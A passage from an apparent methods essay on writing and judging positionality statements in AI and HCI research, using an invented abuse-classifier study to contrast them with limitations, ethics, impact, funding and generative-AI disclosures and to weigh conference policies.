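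Co-authors may be comfortable with different amounts of disclosure, and Ménard and colleagues recommend that they discuss this. A workable rule is that each author can veto the disclosure of facts about themselves without giving a reason, but cannot veto the account of what the team decided. The abuse team's doctoral student should be able to use that veto privately, without having to refuse a supervisor in a meeting.

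Authors may also disagree about what a fact explains. One member of the abuse team might attribute the default threshold to habit in the field, while another thinks the team kept it because most of them had never been threatened. The paper can give each explanation in one sentence, since nothing in the study could show which is right.

### When one author stands for a group

Readers can also give one author too much authority. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfémi O. Táíwò recalls a journalist who offered to hand him a story because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". He is Black, but he was also a professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. He remarks that if he had, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone with each other.

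Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but objects to the habit of deferring to whoever in the room fits the relevant category. Schooling, immigration law and wealth help determine who gets into the room, so those who get in differ systematically from the people they are supposed to represent. He grants that the person deferred to may well know more than anyone else present, but he would rather change who is present. His example is Flint, Michigan, where officials insisted that contaminated water was safe. Residents worked with scientists who had laboratories, handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and showed that the official report was wrong.

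One member of the abuse team gets weekly threats and is also an academic with a salary and colleagues to turn to. That person's view that a missed post is four times as bad as a wrongful flag is one informed judgement, but the team could measure what targets of abuse want only by asking many of them.

### What real statements tell a reader

Septiandri and colleagues audited where the people in FAccT's datasets come from. The researchers state that they are men from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran and Italy who work in the United Kingdom, in fields ranging from privacy to urbanism, but they don't connect any of this to a decision. Just below, in their description of the data, they explain that they counted reused datasets repeatedly, partly to motivate researchers to consider under-represented countries. This theory of change affected one of their headline results, the American share of participants.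 Readers learn more about the research from that explanation than from the four nationalities.

Olteanu and colleagues describe each author in turn and mention no demographic facts. The lead author studies how unstated values shape research, another has spent years trying to connect research communities, a third has been involved with FAccT for five years, and the fourth studies invisible labour in technology. Readers learn that this call for more reflection comes from people already committed to it. The fourth author's research may also explain the paper's warning that new requirements could burden overworked practitioners, but readers have to make that connection themselves. Two of the authors work at Microsoft, and the team does not say whether that mattered.

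*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), an interview study of disabled people who use AI assistants, is the most informative recent example because readers can see from it which parts of the data to treat with caution and why. The first author is disabled, uses such assistants daily and told participants so. The team believes this made participants franker about their frustrations, but has no interviews by a non-disabled researcher for comparison. The team also acknowledges that when a question wasn't working, the interviewer sometimes offered her own experience as an example, which could have led participants towards similar answers. The team therefore treats the design ideas she brought to the interviews as her own, not as findings from participants.

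*The Accessibility Paradox* states that both researchers are sighted and have worked in the technology industry, and that this shaped their questions, but it gives no example. It is more specific about their response, which was to send the full manuscript to every participant. Those who replied agreed with the interpretation, which is mildly reassuring, though people who disagreed may have been less inclined to answer.

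Authors can be just as informative without mentioning race, gender or disability. *Organizing in the Digital Age* (2026) discloses that many of its researchers are experienced labour organisers. They recruited through their own networks, which made organisers easier to find and probably easier to talk to. They add that universities often have strained relations with organised labour, so workers may have kept sensitive plans from them. A reader can infer that the sample leans towards people the researchers' contacts know, and that interviewees' silence about strategy is weak evidence that they had none.

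By contrast, *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) describes its researchers as "a diverse group of individuals" of different genders, nationalities and professions, which would fit many other teams. The researchers acknowledge that their existing knowledge guided which studies they reviewed and may have led them to miss some, but a reader can't tell what kinds of studies those might be.

### A statement for the abuse study

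A weak version might read as follows, with some details added to the invented team:

> We are four researchers at a US university, two women and two men. Three of us are white and one is Asian American. Our backgrounds are in computer science, statistics and linguistics, and we are all native English speakers. One of us has experienced online abuse. Our identities may have influenced this research.

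Every sentence is true, and a reader who finishes it knows nothing new about the classifier. Here is a rewritten version, which assumes that the team negotiated its contract before signing:

> Two of us learned the field from datasets that list each post separately, so we first planned to show annotators posts alone. In a pilot, annotators called 61 per cent of posts abusive when they saw them alone and 46 per cent when they also saw the two preceding posts. We showed the conversation in the full study because we expect moderators to read it before acting on a flag. One of us regularly receives threats online and considers a missed post four times as harmful as a wrongful flag, which implies a threshold of 0.2 for flagging a post. The rest of us had accepted the default of 0.5. None of us has had a post removed, so we interviewed eight people who have. Several considered wrongful flags the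 greater harm, so we added a threshold of 0.8. We report results for all three thresholds. The ratio of four to one is our colleague's own judgement and may not be typical of people who receive threats. We chose English posts because we could check the labels ourselves, although we could have recruited readers of other languages. A social media company pays one of us and supplied the posts for the pilot. Our contract lets the company delay our papers by 60 days and remove confidential material, but not error rates. We report the error rates of the company's own filter.

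| In the weak version | In the rewritten version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and race | Left out | Nobody could name a decision that they affected |
| Three academic fields | One habit from the authors' training, with the pilot's result | Readers can see how much the habit would have changed the labels |
| "Native English speakers" | The choice of English posts | The authors' language made this convenient but did not force it |
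| "Experienced online abuse" | A ratio, a threshold and a caution about who it represents | Readers can disagree with the ratio and use another threshold |
| No mention of removed posts | The missing experience and the eight interviews | It explains where the third threshold came from |
| No mention of the company | What it paid for, supplied and could control | Readers can judge its influence for themselves |
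| "May have influenced this research" | Left out | It is true of every study |

Leaving out gender and race could be a mistake if all four members share a blind spot, so the team could first show its list of decisions to an outsider. The rewritten statement also omits that one author built the older classifier used as a comparison, because choosing that classifier did not affect the finding.

The member who gets threats may not want them mentioned at all, because the people sending them might read the paper. The second paragraph can then reveal no personal identity or experience:

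> We disagreed about how harmful a missed post is compared with a wrongful flag. Our estimates ranged from equally harmful to four times as harmful, which implies thresholds from 0.5 down to 0.2. We also interviewed eight people who have had posts removed. Several considered wrongful flags more harmful, so we added a threshold of 0.8. We report results for all three thresholds.

Readers no longer learn that the highest estimate came from someone with direct experience of threats, which some would have counted in its favour. They can still see the disagreement, compare the errors at each threshold and choose for themselves. Withholding such details usually does more harm in an interview study. If *When Disability Disclosure Travels* had left out its first author's disability, readers could not have understood why participants spoke to her as they did.

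## Keeping the statement apart from limitations, ethics, impact and funding disclosures

The abuse team's rewritten statement covers its members' training, its choice of English posts, the company's funding and the terms of the contract. Conferences already have other places for several of these. If the team puts everything in one closing paragraph, reviewers may miss information they need to judge the method, and readers may think that a remark about the authors has dealt with a fault in the data.

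Olteanu and colleagues separate four subjects that papers often run together. Positionality concerns the authors' backgrounds, ethical considerations concern how they did the work, limitations concern what the method can't show, and adverse impact concerns what may follow once the paper is published and other people use it. For example, if a study hires crowd workers to label harmful posts, what the work does to those workers is an ethical matter. The paper may also encourage other teams to hire people for the same job, which is an impact.

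These subjects are related. For example, an author's position can help readers guess which harms that author would overlook. Olteanu and colleagues suggest that authors list possible harms before thinking about remedies, because otherwise they may list only the harms they know how to fix.

Most papers also need to disclose competing interests and, more recently, any use of generative AI. The table sets out all six.

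| Statement | Question it answers | Evidence it needs | Place in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positionality | How did the authors' background, experience or goals affect the work? | A decision or interpretation that they affected | Beside that decision in the method section, or at the end |
| Ethical considerations | How did the researchers treat people during the study? | Consent, pay, protection from harm, any ethics board's decision | At the end, with pay and recruitment also in the method section |
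| Limitations | What can the method not show, and where might the results fail? | A test if possible; otherwise the assumption and what happens if it is false | Main text, or a section of its own |
| Adverse impact | What harm could others do with the work? | Who is likely to use it, on whom, and with what errors | Discussion, or at the end |
| Competing interests | Who had a stake in the result, and what could they control? | Grants, salaries, gifts, contract terms | At the end of the final version |
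| Generative AI | What did a language model do? | The tool, its version and the task | At the end for help with writing; in the method section for labels or analysis |

### What a limitations section has to do

Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) define limitations as drawbacks in a study's design or execution that may affect its findings and claims. They worked with 30 researchers to develop *REAL ML*, a set of exercises. Authors using them first look for sources of limitations: constraints they could not avoid, surprises such as a failed experiment, and their own decisions. On a worksheet, they then give each limitation a type, such as generalizability (whether the results hold elsewhere) or robustness (whether the results hold under small changes in the assumptions). Finally, they write down what they could have done instead and what different readers need to know.

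The list of decisions that can produce limitations includes the composition of the research team. The researchers' position can therefore cause a limitation, but either can occur without the other. American researchers who hire annotators in ten countries avoid a narrow set of labels. British researchers end up with one if they hire only Americans because a crowdwork platform makes that easy.

One worked example on the worksheet is close to the abuse study. A team that paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label comments as toxic admits that these labels may not match the opinions of the platform's users. It lists alternatives, such as hiring those users or writing more detailed instructions, and says its claims are specific to the views of the people it hired. This is much better than "our labels may be biased", because readers learn whose views the labels contain. But they still don't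 know how different the users' labels would have been, and the worksheet has no column for how to find that out.

The tool also comes late in a project, because Smith and colleagues meant it mainly for the writing stage. Several researchers they interviewed said they would have changed their plans if they had thought about limitations sooner. There is little evidence that the tool helps even at the writing stage. Four researchers tried a near-final version on papers they were writing and felt better prepared to write about limitations, but all four were close collaborators of the designers or came from the same institutions.

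Smith and colleagues cite a distinction between three ways of writing about limitations. In an abuse-detection study with only American annotators, researchers could confess the limitation ("we regret that all our annotators were American"), dismiss it ("all our annotators were American, as is common in the field"), or reflect on how it affects the findings ("our error rates measure agreement with American readers, including on posts from elsewhere"). Only the last helps someone decide whether to use the classifier in Britain.

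Over half of the participants in the study feared that admitting limitations would get their papers rejected. One complained that reviewers reject papers for mentioning too few limitations or too many. Participants also disagreed about how to discuss things that authors have not tested. One wanted every "I don't know" made explicit, while another compared speculative warnings to the advice that pregnant women received for decades without anyone checking it. Authors can state a known gap as a fact, such as "We did not test posts from India", but if they add a guess about its effects, such as "Our classifier may be unfair to Indian users", they should say that it is a guess.

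### What the conferences require

For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS (2026) encourages a limitations section and requires authors to complete a checklist. ICML requires an impact statement, but its call for papers has no rule about a limitations section. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for the main language processing conferences, requires a section titled "Limitations" and rejects papers that lack one without reviewing them. Of the four, only ACM FAccT, which updated its author guide in August 2026 for the 2027 conference, has rules that provide for a positionality statement.

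| | Limitations | Ethics and impact | Money | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Separate section encouraged, within the nine-page limit | Questions in the checklist; no separate section needed | Funding and competing interests over 36 months, in the final version | In the method, if an important, original or non-standard part of it |
| ICML | No separate section required | Impact statement required, outside the page limit | Confidential disclosure at submission, summary in the final version | Authors encouraged to explain notable uses in their research |
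| ACL Rolling Review | Section required, outside the page limit | Checklist required; ethics section optional | Confidential disclosure at submission; grants named in the final version | Disclosure required for research, coding or writing, except minor help such as spell checking |
| ACM FAccT | In the main body | One optional statement for both, included at submission | Optional statement, in the final version only | Statement required, even from authors who used none |

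Page limits affect what authors write. At NeurIPS, discussion of limitations counts toward the limit, so it takes space from the results. NeurIPS (2021) brought societal impact inside the limit too and added a ninth page to make room. ACL authors can write about limitations at any length, but ACL Rolling Review forbids new experiments, figures or analysis in that section. Authors who want to report a test of a limitation must therefore put it in the main paper, where reviewers will examine it like any other result.

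Authors can satisfy some of these rules without much thought. For work with no unusual implications, ICML provides a stock sentence that mentions possible societal consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The abuse team could paste it in, even though its classifier would help decide whose posts are removed. However, ICML notes that the sentence will be visible if someone later flags the paper for ethics review.

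The ACL rules have no category for positionality, but they don't exclude it. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) requires any nontechnical material to be essential to the technical content, and authors have to state how it contributes. A sentence explaining why the team first planned to show posts alone should meet this requirement, but a list of the authors' identities should not.

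FAccT's guide says that its closing statements are "not meant for the discussion of limitations of your methodology", which belongs in the main body. Only the closing statement on generative AI is compulsory. In it, authors name any tool they used to prepare the manuscript and describe what they used it for. They may use a language model for formatting, grammar or fluency but not to generate text.

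### One fact in six statements

Suppose all the annotators in the abuse study live in the United States, while the posts come from English speakers all over the world. The annotators' location goes in the method section, along with their number and how the team found them. ACL Rolling Review asks for annotators' basic demographic and geographic characteristics in its checklist, but for nothing similar about authors. The annotators' location has a different use in each of the other statements.

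All four researchers live in the United States, and they treated American usage as ordinary English without discussing it. They interviewed eight people about removed posts. They noticed their assumption only when one of them, a woman in Leeds, described losing a post that contained the British slang word for a cigarette, which is a slur in American English. The positionality statement can say that the team had not considered readers outside the United States until that interview.

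**Limitations.** The labels record how Americans read the posts. On posts from Leeds, the classifier's error rate measures how often its output differs from the American readers' labels, and those readers may have misunderstood the posts.

**Ethics.** The annotators' country matters here because of pay. NeurIPS requires researchers to pay crowdworkers at least the minimum hourly rate where the work is done, and ACL Rolling Review asks authors to discuss whether pay is adequate for the country where participants live. The team should report what it paid per hour and how it warned annotators about the abuse they would read.

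**Adverse impact.** The company may use the classifier in countries where nobody has checked the labels, and remove harmless posts there. Other researchers may train their own models on the labels as if they were judgements about English in general. The team can reduce the second risk by stating in the dataset's documentation that the judgements are American.

The competing interests statement doesn't need to mention the annotators' country, because the university paid them and the company had no say in where they lived. If the company had asked for Americans because most of its advertising income came from the United States, its request would belong in both the competing interests statement and the method section.

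An annotator's country is little help in interpreting a label that came from a chatbot. The team should ask its annotators whether they used one and report the answer in the method section. FAccT's statement on generative AI covers only the preparation of the manuscript, so a team could fill it in correctly without telling reviewers that a language model had produced some of the labels.

### When "we are American researchers" replaces a limitation

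Suppose the paper omits all of this and ends with one sentence: "We are American researchers, and our perspective may have shaped this work." Readers can't tell from this where the annotators live, since an American team could have hired people in Leeds or Lagos. A reader who guesses correctly still doesn't know whether the classifier flags too many British posts or too few. The sentence also makes the problem sound like an unchangeable fact about the authors, when a different job advertisement would have avoided it.

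The team could have tested the limitation instead. Its test set contains 300 posts whose writers give a British location. The team would recruit 50 people in Britain to label 30 of these posts each, so that every post gets five labels. Five people labelling all 300 posts would produce the same number of labels, but one person with unusual views would then affect every post. Any two groups of annotators will sometimes disagree, even if they live in the same country, so the team would also recruit 50 new people in the United States to do the same job.

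| Who labelled the 300 British posts | Posts with the majority label "abusive" | Posts labelled differently from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original American annotators | 24 | – |
| New American annotators | 23 | 5 |
| British annotators | 13 | 15 |

The two American groups almost agree. The British group differs from the original annotators on 15 posts, of which the Americans had called 13 abusive and two acceptable. If disagreements were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. The test takes 3,000 labels, 3 per cent of the number in the full study.

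The limitations section can now include details that a moderator in Manchester could act on. American readers called 8 per cent of the British posts abusive, British readers called about 4 per cent of them abusive, and the team did not test posts from other countries.

The team could also remove the limitation for Britain. If British posts make up the same share of the whole dataset as of the test set, there are about 1,500 of them. With 300 already done, the other 1,200 would need 6,000 labels. The team would first have to decide whether British readers are the right standard for British posts, because more labels can't settle that question. India, Nigeria and many other places would still be untested, and the paper should say so.

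The positionality statement is still useful. The test shows how much the choice of annotators mattered, but not why four careful people failed to think of it. Knowing why might help another American team before it hires annotators.

### Reviewers who never see the statement

Harding's strong objectivity holds that researchers' own assumptions are part of the study. If so, reviewers should be able to examine those assumptions too, because reviewers, unlike readers of the published paper, can still ask for another experiment.

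FAccT's rules make it difficult to keep positionality statements apart from other disclosures. The guide's entry on these statements excludes them from the anonymous submission only "if the information shared might identify the authors". But its paragraph on anonymity lists them with acknowledgements, author contributions and competing interests among the sections that "should not be included at submission time", and FAccT may reject a paper that breaks the policy without reviewing it. Cautious authors will therefore leave the statement out even if it wouldn't identify them. If it contains the team's only account of its position, reviewers can't use that account to help improve the study, though readers can still learn from it after publication.

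The case for anonymity is still strong. Reviewers who know who wrote a paper may favour a famous laboratory, or mark down an author because of gender or country. A statement about identity can lead to the same judgements even without a name. Olteanu and colleagues warn that it can also identify an author who discloses something few people share. Suppose that 2,000 people could plausibly have written a paper on detecting abuse. If one in 20 of them shares the first trait the author mentions, one in 25 shares the second, and the traits are unrelated, only about four people have both. Authors with common traits run much less risk, so showing reviewers every statement would mostly expose people who are already unusual in the field.

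Fortunately, reviewers can judge most decisions without knowing who made them. The abuse team could put this in its method section:

> All our annotators live in the United States. We had not considered annotators elsewhere until an interviewee in Britain described having a post removed over a word that is harmless there. We then had 50 people in Britain and 50 more in the United States relabel the 300 test posts from Britain. The British group labelled 13 of them abusive, and the new American group labelled 23. Nobody on our team has worked as a moderator.

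A reviewer can see what the team assumed, how it discovered this and what difference the assumption made, and can ask why the team tested only Britain. The last sentence discloses something about the authors, but it is safe because it is true of most researchers. Saying what nobody on a team has done usually rules out very few possible authors, far fewer than saying that one member gets weekly threats.

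Some relevant facts are too revealing even for this, and ICML already has a procedure for one kind, financial conflicts. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, authors disclose these conflicts at submission, but only the program chairs and the integrity chair can see them. If a conflict matters for judging the paper, the program chairs may pass on limited details while protecting the authors' anonymity. Accepted papers then carry a short summary. One of ICML's examples is industry funding for work that evaluates the funder's product. The abuse team is in this position, since the company funds it and it reports the errors of the company's keyword filter.

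A conference could treat positionality in the same way. For instance, the chairs might tell reviewers that no author speaks the language of the posts, without revealing anything else. This would add to the chairs' work. They would also have to recognise which facts matter, and they could share the authors' blind spots.

ICML also lets readers check what reviewers knew. For each accepted paper, it publishes the original submission alongside the final version and the anonymised reviews. If the abuse team mentioned its American annotators only after acceptance, anyone could see this by comparing the two versions.

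Interview studies are harder to fit into anonymous review, because reviewers may need to know how the interviewer relates to the participants. Authors can describe the relationship in general terms in the method section, as in "the interviewer has the same condition as the participants and told them so". But if only a dozen researchers work on that condition, the sentence may identify the author, and a confidential note to the chairs would be safer.

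## Judging a statement, and whether venues should ask for one

In its 2024 call for papers, ACM FAccT strongly encouraged authors to explain how their background and experiences had shaped their work. Papers were limited to 14 pages, but authors could add a page of closing statements if they covered ethical concerns, positionality and adverse impact, so anyone who wanted the extra page just to discuss ethics also had to write something about positionality. Schroeder and colleagues, who reviewed FAccT's positionality statements, report that the recommendation dramatically increased the use of such statements.

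A venue can get statements by asking for them, but whether it should ask depends partly on what authors write. Several groups of researchers have read enough published statements to give a fair idea of what they contain.

### How often authors write them

In *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups*, Sannon and Forte (2022) searched 2,823 papers from 2010 to 2020 for work on privacy among people who face exclusion or discrimination, such as disabled people and undocumented immigrants. They found 88 papers. One might expect such papers to describe the researchers' relation to the participants, but only 20 did.

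| Type of venue | Papers | Report positionality | Discuss research ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCI | 55 | 14 (25%) | 30 (55%) |
| Communication | 18 | 6 (33%) | 3 (17%) |
| Privacy and security | 15 | 0 | 10 (67%) |

None of the 15 papers from privacy venues included a statement of the researchers' position, although 20 of the 88 papers overall did. If the statements had been distributed at random, this would happen only about 1.4 per cent of the time, so the absence probably reflects a custom at those venues. Authors there discussed ethics more often than any other group, while communication researchers wrote about their own position twice as often as about ethics. A missing statement is poor evidence that authors were careless, because they may work in a field where nobody writes one.

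Statements were rarer still in software engineering. de Sousa, de Souza Santos and Gama (2024), in *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, searched 131 studies of diversity in the field, none later than May 2020, for four terms. "Reflexivity" and "positionality" appeared in none of them. "Position statement" appeared in two, but one of these only cited a work with those words in its title, which leaves one explicit statement. "Bias" appeared in 85, and four papers dealt with the authors' position indirectly. The search could have missed authors who described themselves without using any of the four terms, and "positionality" has become more common in computing since 2020.

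Machine learning papers are the closest to the abuse study. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Personae?*, reviewed 63 papers published at leading AI and language processing venues between 2023 and April 2025. In each paper, researchers gave a language model a persona, a short description of a person for it to imitate or adapt to, such as "I am a woman. I have 2 kids." None of the papers had an explicit positionality statement or acknowledged that the authors' backgrounds might have influenced the design, although most had a limitations section.

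Researchers who write personae have to decide which facts make up a person. Gender figured in 25 of the papers, disability in five and military service in one. In 43 per cent of the papers, the personae stood for a "general population" that the authors did not define further. A third of the authors' affiliations were American. The researchers' position could easily have affected which facts and populations they chose, though the counts can't show that it did. Batzner and colleagues add a positionality question to their checklist for such studies. In their limitations section, they write that their perspectives "inevitably shaped" their results, but they don't say how.

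*Exploring Positionality in HCI* (Singh, Dechant and colleagues, 2025), a review of 11 years of CHI papers, reports that authors often reserve statements for more sensitive subjects. Under that custom, a team that interviewed victims of online abuse would write a statement, but a team that trained a classifier to detect abuse might not, even though it decides which posts the software flags.

### What authors write

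Most authors who write a statement say only who they are. In Sannon and Forte's sample, one or more authors typically disclosed that they belonged to the group they were studying. Few mentioned that they did not belong to it, and most did not discuss how their position might have affected the research. Singh and colleagues found the same omission at CHI, and Schroeder and colleagues found it at FAccT. The samples overlap a little, since 24 of Sannon and Forte's papers came from CHI. But the three groups of researchers read papers from different venues and years, so the omission is unlikely to be peculiar to one conference.

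Singh and colleagues surveyed 75 people in HCI and report that statements are often viewed as a box-ticking exercise. The software engineering team emailed 285 authors and got 21 replies, probably from people who already knew the term. Several respondents said they dealt with their own biases by working in mixed teams, and one found a statement hard to include because reviewers must not know who wrote the paper.

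None of this shows that FAccT's recommendation made statements worse. Before 2024, most authors who wrote a statement did so by choice, and people who volunteer tend to have something to say. Suppose that 10 of every 100 papers had a statement before the recommendation, and six of those named a decision that the authors' position had affected. Suppose that afterwards 60 have a statement and 16 name such a decision. The share of useful statements has fallen from 60 to 27 per cent, but readers have 10 more useful ones. They also have 40 more that name no such decision, some of which reveal facts that the authors might have preferred to keep private. A venue judging its policy has to weigh both increases, because the percentage alone could mislead it.

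### Five questions for judging a statement

The faults that these reviewers describe suggest what a reader should look for:

1. Which decision or interpretation might have gone differently with other authors?
2. Do the authors mention relevant experience that they lack, as well as experience that they have?
3. Do they present something they chose as something they could not help?
4. If a company employed or funded them, what could it control?
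5. What did they do about any of this, and can a reader check whether it worked?

One of the software engineering papers is a good test case. Its authors had surveyed developers about gender and performance, and worried that they had misread the answers. They said that several researchers had evaluated the data and that "the author team included two women and two men". This partly answers the fifth question because it reports a precaution, but a reader can't tell whether the precaution made any difference.

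The authors could have shown whether gender affected their interpretations with little extra work. Each of the four would have interpreted every answer alone, and the paper would have reported how often they split two against two. Four people can divide into two pairs in three ways, and only one of these puts the women on one side and the men on the other. If the team had split evenly on 21 answers, about seven of those splits would fall along gender lines by chance. Fifteen would suggest that gender affected the interpretations, and readers would want to see those answers.

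In the one paper with an explicit statement, the researchers disclosed that their team included Black women with "strong interests in disrupting the dominant sociocultural norms in computing". This tells readers about the team's experience and aim, but de Sousa and colleagues point out that the researchers did not discuss the biases this closeness might bring. In a related paper, the researchers went further and reported keeping all the variation in their interviews with Black women, including experiences that differed from their own. Readers can look for those experiences in the results, so this answers the fifth question quite well.

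The five questions are for judging the statement, not the research. A fluent writer could answer all of them about a badly designed study, and researchers who have never heard of positionality may do excellent work. Singh and colleagues similarly think that statements can be valuable but shouldn't count as markers of rigour, and that authors should decide what goes in them.

### Three arguments against having statements at all

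In *Positionality and Its Problems*, Savolainen, Casey and colleagues (2023) accept that positionality statements respond to genuine concerns about the limits of knowledge, but they give three reasons why researchers should avoid them.

They argue that a credible statement is impossible, because the position an author describes also limits what the author can see. This is true of much self-diagnosis. The abuse team took American usage for ordinary English, so a statement written in its first month would have left out one of the most important things about its members. Harding would agree, since she complained that people can't find an assumption by looking harder from the same place.

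But the argument is much stronger against some sentences than others. "Our funder did not influence us" is a claim about the authors' own minds, and readers have little reason to believe it. "The company can delay our papers by 60 days" describes a contract. "We had not considered annotators in Britain until an interviewee there told us about a removed post" describes an event. The team could report this oversight because someone outside the team had revealed it, and the relabelling test then measured how much it mattered. The argument also applies to limitations sections, since authors can't list weaknesses they haven't noticed, but that is no reason to abolish them. An incomplete account is still useful if readers don't assume it is complete.

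Their second argument is that statements are unnecessary. They think science reduces bias through the integrity of a collective process, so the biographies of individual scholars don't matter. They would rather improve the rules under which researchers compete and insist on transparent, rigorous methods.

*Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), by the philosopher Helen Longino, contains the best-known version of the idea that objectivity is collective. Longino argues that evidence supports a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. For example, the classifier's 142 errors in 4,000 posts are evidence that it detects abuse well only if the original annotators' labels are the right standard. Values can enter through such assumptions, often unnoticed by the people who hold them. Longino therefore treats objectivity as something a community has to a greater or lesser degree, depending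 on how well its members criticise one another. The four conditions she sets are recognised places for criticism, shared standards for judging it, members who change their beliefs in response to it, and equal intellectual authority among qualified people, so that nobody wins an argument by having more power.

On this account, a research community corrects an assumption only if someone in it can see the assumption. Competition doesn't guarantee that anyone will. A rival laboratory gains by exposing an error in the abuse team's code, but if it also hired American annotators, it has no reason to question that choice and some reason not to.

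Suppose that three American reviewers read the paper, which mentions the annotators' country only in passing, and each has a 2 per cent chance of noticing that this is a problem. The chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.98³, or 6 per cent. Replacing one of them with a British reviewer who has a 30 per cent chance raises this to 1 − 0.98² × 0.7, or 33 per cent. If all three reviewers are American but the authors write plainly that they treated American readings as the standard, and this gives each reviewer a 40 per cent chance, the combined chance is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. The size of the benefit depends on these invented figures, but stating the assumption helps every reviewer, not just one.

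Longino's account therefore supports disclosure, mainly of assumptions. Critics need to know what the authors took for granted, but usually not the authors' race or gender. Her fourth condition is even a reason for caution, because authority is no longer equal if readers weigh an argument by who made it.

That is close to Savolainen and colleagues' third argument, which is that asking scholars about themselves undermines the norms that keep research impartial, such as anonymous review. Pownall and Cordoba, psychologists who favour statements in quantitative as well as qualitative work, offer a partial reply in *Positionality statements are relevant for all research*. They say that statements are not about "ranking researchers according to identity". Readers may still use them that way, as some of the HCI researchers whom Liang and colleagues interviewed feared, even though most authors no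 doubt don't intend it.

Of the three arguments, this is the strongest objection to statements in their usual form. It is a much weaker objection to an account of decisions, which reviewers can assess without learning who the authors are. Savolainen and colleagues' alternative, transparency about method, seems to include such an account. Pownall and Cordoba want readers to see "how alternative assumptions might lead to different conclusions", which also requires information about method. The two sides disagree more about disclosing biography than about explaining method.

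Some of the dispute arises because people use one name for different kinds of document. *The Retreat to Positionality Statements* (2026), a critique in *Theory & Psychology*, describes positionality as the practice of disclosing personal characteristics thought to influence the work. Many published statements fit that description, but the abuse team's rewritten statement mostly doesn't, because it is about a habit of the field, a contract and some interviews.

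### Objections from people who care about power

Other critics think that statements demand too little of researchers. Gani and Khan (2024), in *Positionality statements as a function of coloniality*, write about international relations, where scholars increasingly declare their privilege to reveal unequal power. They argue that such a declaration can treat a hierarchy between people as more solid than it is, and then advertise and reproduce it. For example, authors who mention their elite education also remind readers of their status. Gani and Khan also suspect that the declaration relieves the author's guilt.

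Subramani, who works on health ethics at the University of Sydney, makes a related objection to thin statements in global health research. She argues that they can be strategies for securing "moral innocence", in which researchers acknowledge their power and feel better but keep it. She wants accountability instead of declarations, and thinks researchers have to keep dealing with their complicity after they have admitted it.

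The abuse team could easily do what Subramani describes by writing that its funding "places us in a privileged relation to the platform's users" and then signing whatever the company sent. The team gave up some goodwill by negotiating a contract that didn't make error rates confidential, and this changed what the public can learn. A reader who shares Subramani's concern can therefore ask what the authors changed, gave up or handed over to others. Still, it would be unfair to expect a paragraph in a paper to redistribute power. If authors deleted the paragraph, the hierarchy would remain and readers would know less about it, so this objection doesn't support Savolainen and colleagues' remedy.

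Critics of positionality statements also differ in their politics. *Positionality Powers*, a paper for a 2026 sociology conference, attributes some recent criticism to anti-feminists. Scholars who oppose colonial hierarchies criticise the statements too, so anti-feminism can't be the whole explanation.

### Reflexivity as a virtue, and reflexivity as a record

The sociologist Michael Lynch raised a more basic doubt in 2000, in *Against Reflexivity as an Academic Virtue and Source of Privileged Knowledge*. Sociologists had come to treat reflexivity as a virtue in itself, one that exposed hidden choices and gave reflexive scholars an advantage over naive colleagues. Lynch pointed out that they used the word in many different senses. In the sense he took from ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday activity, everyone is reflexive all the time, because people constantly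 make their actions understandable to others. Reflexivity in this sense can't distinguish good scholars from bad ones. In more demanding senses, what an act of reflection reveals depends on who does it and how, and it may reveal nothing.

Lynch's point fits the abuse study well. A team that had never heard of Haraway could have learned just as much by running the pilot with 400 posts, and a team that spent a month discussing its identities instead would have learned less about the labels. Authors therefore deserve no credit for saying that they were reflexive. But Lynch's argument leaves open whether a particular prompt, such as asking who would have chosen differently, makes teams more likely to think of the pilot, and researchers could test this.

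McDonald and Seberger analysed how 919 publications cited a 2019 paper, co-written by McDonald, on when qualitative researchers should measure agreement between the people who code their data. They also read some of the CHI and CSCW papers closely. Authors often described their work as interpretation while also meeting expectations about agreement and validation that come from measurement. McDonald and Seberger think both agreement scores and identity statements can become procedures that authors perform to look rigorous. They propose "generative reflexivity" instead, in which researchers are humble about their interpretations and trace in their papers how they arrived at them.

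For the abuse team's eight interviews, such a trace might read like this:

> We first grouped the woman in Leeds with people whose posts moderators had removed by mistake. When we compared her account with our labelling instructions, we noticed that our own annotators would probably have called her post abusive. We then stopped treating her case as a moderator's error. We reread the other seven interviews for words whose meaning depends on the reader's country and found one more.

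A reader can disagree with this at a specific point, for example by arguing that the moderator did make a mistake. The passage also shows the team changing its mind, which a list of identities can't do. But researchers can tidy up the story afterwards, so they should write it from dated notes. In an interview study, the interviewer's identity can also help shape an interpretation, as it did when a disabled researcher interviewed disabled users of AI assistants. A complete trace would then have to include that identity, which McDonald and Seberger would put in the background.

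### Four policies for a venue

| Policy | Example | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a statement | ACM RESPECT 2026 | Authors in every field have to consider the question | Authors disclose too much or write filler |
| Recommend one | ACM FAccT 2024 | Many more authors write one | Authors may feel that they can't refuse |
| Permit one | ACM FAccT 2027 | Authors with something useful to say have room for it | Fields without the custom carry on as before |
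| Ask for a decision record | The abuse team's list of decisions | Anonymous reviewers can check it | It can miss relationships with participants |

ACM RESPECT, a conference on equity in computing and computing education, lists the statement as part of every kind of paper. In research papers it comes just before the methods. In *RESPECT AI Statement*, Medina-Kim explains that the conference does this because all knowledge is socially situated. Every submission must focus on at least one group that computing has excluded or under-represented, so most authors will have a relation to the people they study that readers would want to know about. This makes the case for requiring a statement stronger here than almost anywhere else in computing.

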